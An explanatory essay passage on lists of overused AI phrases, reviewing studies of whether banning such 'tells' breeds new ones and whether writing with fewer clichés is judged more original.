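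The experiment shows that people pick up words from a chatbot, but it tested this only over a few minutes and with everyday objects. The podcasts cover years of real speech but can't rule out every other cause, and the program that screened out scripted episodes was only about 90 percent accurate. According to Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, a student project supervised by Tom Juzek reached similar conclusions about podcasts, though Juzek stressed that such an influence is very hard to prove. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found early signs of this influence in talks at machine-learning conferences, where words such as "significant" became more common, but speakers often prepare those talks in writing.

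If the same changes occur in writing, they could noticeably distort a phrase list. For a word that a model uses 3 times as often as people do, the ratio would fall to 2 if people used the word 50 percent more, and rise to 4.6 if they used it 35 percent less.

Graphite avoids this problem by using only articles from before ChatGPT. That baseline contains no AI text, but it becomes outdated as the way people write changes. A newer baseline would be more relevant but much harder to keep free of AI text, since Graphite estimates that models now write half of the articles published online. Druck has also heard from people who say they are changing how they write to avoid sounding like AI, though Graphite hasn't studied this systematically.

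### Did bans cause the new habits?

The reason models change matters to a developer deciding whether to train against a list, because the developer may gain little if the training itself produces the new habits. It hardly matters to someone who maintains a benchmark, since the list needs replacing either way.

Comparing successive models can't settle this, because they differ in too many ways. A new base model, trained on different data, would favour different phrases even if nobody had banned any. The newer data also contains more text by earlier models, so some old habits could return through the same kind of loop that spread ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. Raters' apparent dislike of famous AI words such as "delve" could also change a model's vocabulary without a ban.

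Developers also retrain models for other reasons. Wu and colleagues cite an OpenAI note on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in two GPT-6 models, and an Anthropic page that describes Opus 5.5 as putting its main point earlier. Training a model to be clear about what is important could make "this matters" more common even if no other phrase were banned. Druck suggests that companies may have less control over such quirks than people expect.

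The data Graphite released would allow a better test than counting new tells. If suppression causes replacement, new tells should tend to serve the same purposes as the ones that disappeared. Full stops seem to have replaced em dashes in this way, and Astra's "rather than" may have replaced "not X, but Y". A researcher could ask people to sort old and new tells by purpose, without telling them which are which, then check whether the new ones tend to share a purpose with the old ones that declined most sharply. Turnover between versions that show no sign of suppression would provide a comparison. Even a clear result could have another explanation, because raters who reward emphasis would favour new emphatic phrases with or without a ban.

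A controlled experiment would separate these causes. The researcher would train two copies of one model on the same data with the same rewards, but penalize only one copy for using listed phrases. The researcher would then compile a new list of tells for each copy from its answers to the same prompts. Suppose the penalized copy has 1,400 tells that the original model didn't have, and the other copy has 1,300. The ban would account for only about 100 of the new tells, but a researcher who compared the penalized copy only with the original model would attribute all 1,400 to the ban.

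Training also involves chance, so the researcher would have to train both versions several times to know whether a difference of 100 was due to chance. A third version could penalize ordinary phrases that the model doesn't overuse. If it developed just as many new habits, the cause would be penalizing any phrases at all, rather than removing an overused one. Repeating the experiment with a different base model would show whether the result depends on the model's existing tendencies, as the redistribution theory predicts.

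Commercial developers could run this experiment on their own models, and outsiders could run a smaller version on an open model. The original Gemma and the copy trained with FTPO are already a suitable pair for comparing character names. To extend the comparison to phrases and sentence patterns, they would mainly need another copy that had the same amount of training without the banlist, and a new count.

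## Whether writing with fewer clichés is judged more original

Even if a list always contained exactly the phrases the latest models overuse, a low count would be a sign of originality only if readers found stories with fewer of those phrases more original. The most direct test would be to remove only the stock phrases from a set of stories and ask readers to judge both versions without telling them what had changed. Researchers don't seem to have done quite that, but several studies come close enough to be useful.

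### What copy-editors object to

Shaib and colleagues sorted their 19 experts' definitions of slop, in the wide sense, into seven kinds of fault: too little substance, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, and problems of structure, coherence and tone. Lack of originality isn't one of them. A banlist deals mainly with repetition and formulaic patterns, which fall under structure, and with needlessly complex words, which fall under tone. Nine experts mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned repetition and only two mentioned formulaic patterns.

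The three copy-editors first decided whether each text was slop, then marked the bad passages. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news articles and 0.51 for short answers to search queries. This gives some support to the general idea of deducting points for faults, because the number of faults came fairly close to matching the overall judgment. But people found the faults, not a program, and an editor who had already called an article slop may have looked harder for things to mark.

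The faults that predicted a slop verdict depended on the genre. In short answers, the best predictors were factual errors and poor structure. In news, the significant predictors were irrelevance, thin content, bias, incoherence and tone, but not structure, which is the fault closest to what a phrase list measures.

Shaib and colleagues also tried to predict the verdicts automatically. Features of sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses are nested, worked better than features of vocabulary, but still scored only 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A list of overused phrases might have done better than their general vocabulary features. In any case, readers don't expect a news article or an answer to a search query to be original in the way a story should be.

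### Clichés and trained readers

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated the styles of 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, worked from the same instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated readers without creative-writing training then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. Going by the study's odds ratios, the trained writers judged the AI excerpt better written about a quarter of the time, and the general readers about 57 percent of the time.

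The trained writers also liked an excerpt less the more confidently Pangram, a detection program, classified it as AI. To see whether clichés were the reason, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible clichés in each excerpt. Two researchers reviewed the lists separately, and they kept only the phrases both accepted as clichés. This is much more careful than counting matches to a fixed list, because the researchers judged each phrase in context.

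Cliché density accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between looking like AI and being disliked. Adding two other features of style raised the figure to 25.4 percent. Clichés seem to count against a text with expert readers, but most of the link had to do with something else. The general readers didn't mark down AI-like writing at all.

The researchers then trained copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The trained writers now preferred the AI excerpt 58 percent of the time and the general readers 70 percent, and Pangram flagged only 3 percent of the new excerpts. The share of the link that clichés explained fell to 1.3 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that the training removed the quirks that readers had disliked. That is probably true, but the 1.3 percent figure is weak evidence, because Pangram flagged almost none of the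 new excerpts and there was little dislike left to explain.

These results concern quality rather than originality. Readers chose which excerpt was better written and were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. The winning excerpts came from models trained to sound like one author, writing scenes the researchers specified in detail. A reader could reasonably find such an excerpt well written and low in clichés but still derivative.

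Tuhin Chakrabarty, the study's first author, had earlier worked with Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu on professional edits to AI prose. According to *Death of the Novel(ty)*, they consulted writers to draw up a taxonomy of recurring faults, including clichés and unnecessary exposition, then had expert writers edit AI passages to correct these faults. They later trained reward models on pairs of passages, treating the edited version as better than the original. Since the editors' main job was to correct faults, the reward models learned something like a negative criterion from these examples.

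*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan et al.) tested one of these reward models on passages in which professional writers had marked creative expressions. Higher scores were associated with higher odds that a writer would call an expression creative (odds ratio 1.30). The effect is modest, and clichés were only one of the faults that the editors corrected. Editors may also have added good phrases while removing bad ones. Still, the result is some of the better evidence that correcting faults and being creative go together.

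### Rare phrases and creative ones

A banlist takes marks off for wording that models use too often. Some researchers do the reverse and give marks for wording that is rare in a huge collection of text. Saakyan and colleagues tested this measure, called n-gram novelty, by calculating the perplexity of each expression:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i)\right)^{-1/N}$$

$N$ is the number of words, and $P(w_i)$ is how often word $i$ follows the words before it in a collection of several trillion tokens. The perplexity is 10 if each word follows the previous ones one time in ten, and 1,000 if each does so one time in a thousand.

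The researchers took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two versions of OLMo, an open model, write passages from summaries. Twenty-six professional writers then read the passages closely and judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, made sense in the passage, and was unusual or surprising. An expression had to pass all three tests to count as creative.

Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative. The odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity, which would raise a 5 percent chance to about 9 percent. About 91 percent of the judgments of the rarest quarter of expressions were negative, but any measure would have a high failure rate because the writers found only 7 percent of all the highlighted expressions novel. A clearer weakness of rarity as a measure is that about a quarter of the creative expressions were more common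 than average.

The words in "Even when you're here, you're not here" are ordinary, but the writer who marked the line admired how it conveyed the narrator's distance from his partner. GPT-5 described a character who "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is an extremely rare phrase but didn't make sense to the writer who judged it.

In the passages by OLMo, rarer wording was less likely to make sense in context. Human passages showed no such pattern. This is a reason for caution about methods that push a model away from its usual wording, since the new wording may only be odd. However, OLMo is a weak model by current standards. A follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 pointed in the same direction, but it used only five passages from each model, so the result could easily be due to chance.

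Measuring originality by rarity in human writing also misses the habits that banlists are good at finding. People seldom use the name Elara, so such a measure would tend to give a story credit for it, even though a reader of many AI stories would recognize the name as a cliché.

Saakyan and colleagues also checked whether passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like contained fewer creative expressions, and found no clear relationship. The result is hard to interpret, because Pangram gave every AI passage a score of 100 percent and, elsewhere in the study, the models' expressions had only about half the odds of being judged creative that human ones had. Taken at face value, it would count against banlists, which mostly measure how much a text resembles AI writing.

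### Sixty models and sixty people

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked people directly about originality. Sixty members of the public and 60 models from 2024 or earlier each wrote stories of about five sentences around sets of three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions ruled out the most obvious plot, which for those words was stamping a letter and sending it. The table gives average ratings for originality out of 5.

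| Judges | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.96 | 2.70 |
| 96 non-experts | 2.48 | 3.47 |
| Three language models | 2.33 | 4.22 |

The experts were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. They gave higher creativity ratings to stories that differed in content from the others written from the same prompt words. The non-experts and the models gave higher ratings to stories that were similar to the others and to stories with more distinct words. Since the models' stories were both longer and more alike, it is hard to tell whether the non-experts liked the similarity or tolerated it for the richer language.

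The disagreement may come more from how many stories each group read than from expertise. Each expert read all 431 stories, while the non-experts read about 14 each on average. Someone might find a magical post office delightful after reading 14 stories, but would probably give it a lower mark after reading 200. The experts also guessed correctly whether a person or a model had written a story 94 percent of the time, so they may have marked down stories they recognized as AI. But the non-experts were right 81 percent of the time and still preferred the models' stories.

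In this case, a phrase list would have led to the same judgment as the experts'. The models wrote at most 240 stories, in which "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times and "in the heart of a" appeared 20 times. No five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

Even with the obvious plot banned, the models kept writing about magical transformations and mysterious transactions, while the human stories covered significantly more themes. Ismayilzada and colleagues didn't collect stories without the ban, so we can't tell whether it led the models to these subjects.

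### The same story in different words

A model can repeat a plot without repeating any phrase. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations ended similarly. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in others the policeman walked with him to show him the way.

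Sixteen of the continuations mentioned a bakery, and a list could ban that word. GPT-4 would then presumably have the policeman send the man past the library instead, as it did in one of the other continuations. The continuations repeat what happens, which GPT-4 can word in many different ways.

Xu and colleagues designed a score for this kind of repetition, which they call *Sui Generis*, Latin for "of its own kind". They divide a story into segments, cut it off after each one, and have a model write many continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checks how many of the continuations contain an event like the one in a later segment. The score for segment $i$ is

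$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations written after segment $j$ that contain the event, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that gives more weight to earlier cuts. If a model produces the event after seeing only the first lines, the event must be very predictable.

Suppose an event occurs in the third segment and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the event appears in 50 percent of continuations after the first segment and 80 percent after the second, it scores 0.54. If it appears in 1 percent after the first segment and 2 percent after the second, it scores 4.37.

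Xu and colleagues scored 100 stories and episode summaries written by people, GPT-4 or Llama 3. The models' plots often recurred in their own continuations and in each other's, while the human plots rarely did. Segments with higher scores tended to surprise human readers more, but the correlation was moderate.

The comparison favours people to some extent, because the continuations all come from models. A human story could be typical of what people write and still score well because it is unlike anything a model writes. If 100 people had continued Kafka's story, many would probably have given directions too. Ismayilzada and colleagues compared a group of people with a group of models, which is fairer in this respect, and the people's stories still varied more.

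In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern argues that existing benchmarks miss this problem because they score each text separately. Gwern proposes a series of automatic tests that look at many outputs together. These are some of them:

- **Telephone game:** a model expands a summary into a story, summarizes the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before the story stops changing.
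- **Same But Different:** after each story, a program adds a one-line summary of it to the prompt and asks for something unlike all the stories so far.
- **Odd One Out:** models see a list of examples and compete to write the one least like them.
- **Shaggy dog stories:** models try to write stories with no moral or punchline. Other models then say what the moral was, and the more they agree, the worse the score.

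Same But Different is in effect a banlist of plots that grows with every story, so a replacement plot would go on the list as soon as it appeared. All such tests can reward nonsense, because nonsense is varied too. A model could prolong the telephone game by introducing random events. Gwern includes a quality check in some of the tests, but those tests then need a judge again.

### Clichés in human fiction

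Studies of human novels can also help show whether clichés go with lower esteem. The full model in *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language*, which used word pairs and grammatical patterns as well as clichés, explained 76.0 percent of the variation in Dutch readers' ratings of how literary novels were. A novel's text can therefore predict much of its literary standing, but the combined figure doesn't show how much the clichés contributed.

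*Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader* describes the survey of about 14,000 readers that produced the ratings. Readers scored novels from 1 to 7 for literary quality, including novels they hadn't read, and a book they thought of as romance, suspense or fantasy had little chance of a high score. If romance novels also contain more clichés, a cliché count would predict low scores even if no reader noticed the clichés. And a novel can be very literary without being original, or the other way round.

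Editors of fiction magazines see the same plots repeatedly, because they read hundreds of stories by people who haven't read each other's. Strange Horizons, an online magazine of speculative fiction, published a list of plots that its editors had seen too often. By its last update, in March 2012, the list had 51 main entries, many with variants. They include a writer with writer's block, an ending that turns out to be a dream, and a title that consists entirely of digits.

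The editors objected to how often the listed ideas appeared, which they were in a good position to judge. They wrote that it wasn't a list of bad stories, and several entries include a note that the idea can work. One of the editors admitted to having written a story of a listed type.

Some writers who had seen the list still sent a story with a listed plot, along with a letter explaining that they had "done something new and unique and different with it". According to the editors, these stories were almost always very similar to others they had seen. Other writers were tempted to treat the list as a challenge, and the editors had to ask people not to send stories that used its entries on purpose. The editors could describe only the writers they noticed, and would not have known about someone who read the list and dropped a story about writer's block.

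The letters also show why it is difficult for writers to judge their own originality. Writers compare a twist they have thought of with the published stories they know, while the editors compare it with everything in their inbox. Judging originality is even harder for a language model, because it usually starts each story with no record of the others it has produced.

The magazine's later editors keep the list online as a "curio" and tell writers not to worry if their stories match it. The list has aged. One entry describes Osama bin Laden being punished in the afterlife, and no entry covers lighthouse keepers.

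George Orwell avoided this problem in his 1946 essay "Politics and the English Language" by telling writers never to use a metaphor, simile or other figure of speech that "you are used to seeing in print". Once people get used to seeing a fresh comparison, the rule applies to it without anyone having to edit a list.

Orwell's rule depends on what the person applying it remembers reading, so two people with different reading will apply it differently. It also covers only figures of speech, so it doesn't apply to a dull plot or an overused name. Software can imitate part of the rule by counting what a model has already written, as the running count of character names did in an earlier experiment, but such a count covers only one model's output rather than everything a person has read.

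### Clean and derivative, clichéd and original

Using a low cliché count as a test of originality involves two false assumptions. One is that a text without clichés must be original, and the other is that an original text can't contain any.

A text can contain no clichés and still be unoriginal. In half of GPT-4's continuations, the policeman says something like "Take the second left and cross the square," which contains no worn-out phrase. A writer could also copy the plot of a famous novel scene by scene in plain, fresh sentences and get a perfect score on a cliché test. Adding more phrases to the list wouldn't help, because both examples repeat story events rather than stock phrases.

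For the second, imagine a story in which a widow sorts her sympathy cards by message. The cards in the largest pile read "he's in a better place", and she posts them to the landlord of the damp flat where the couple lived. The story depends on the cliché, so a program that subtracts a mark for each use would penalize the story for its best idea, and an editor who cut the phrase would remove that idea.

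Someone who maintains a banlist could fairly reply that hardly any useful test is necessary or sufficient in this strict sense. A list only has to be right often enough to justify its cost, which is close to zero. By comparison, Saakyan and colleagues paid their writers about $100 to judge ten passages of about 400 words each.

An invented example shows how useful a cliché list could be. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 short pieces, of which 100 are original, and the list flags 60 percent of the unoriginal pieces and 20 percent of the original ones. If the editor discards every flagged piece, 440 remain, 80 of them original, so the share of original work rises from 10 to 18 percent. At $10 a piece, the editor also saves $5,600 in reading fees, but loses 20 original pieces.

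This only works while people aren't writing to pass the test and models aren't trained to pass it. Suppose the next 1,000 pieces come from a model trained against the same list, which now flags 5 percent of the unoriginal pieces and 2 percent of the original ones. Discarding the flagged pieces leaves 953, of which 98 are original. The share of original pieces rises only from 10 to 10.3 percent, and the editor still has to read almost everything.
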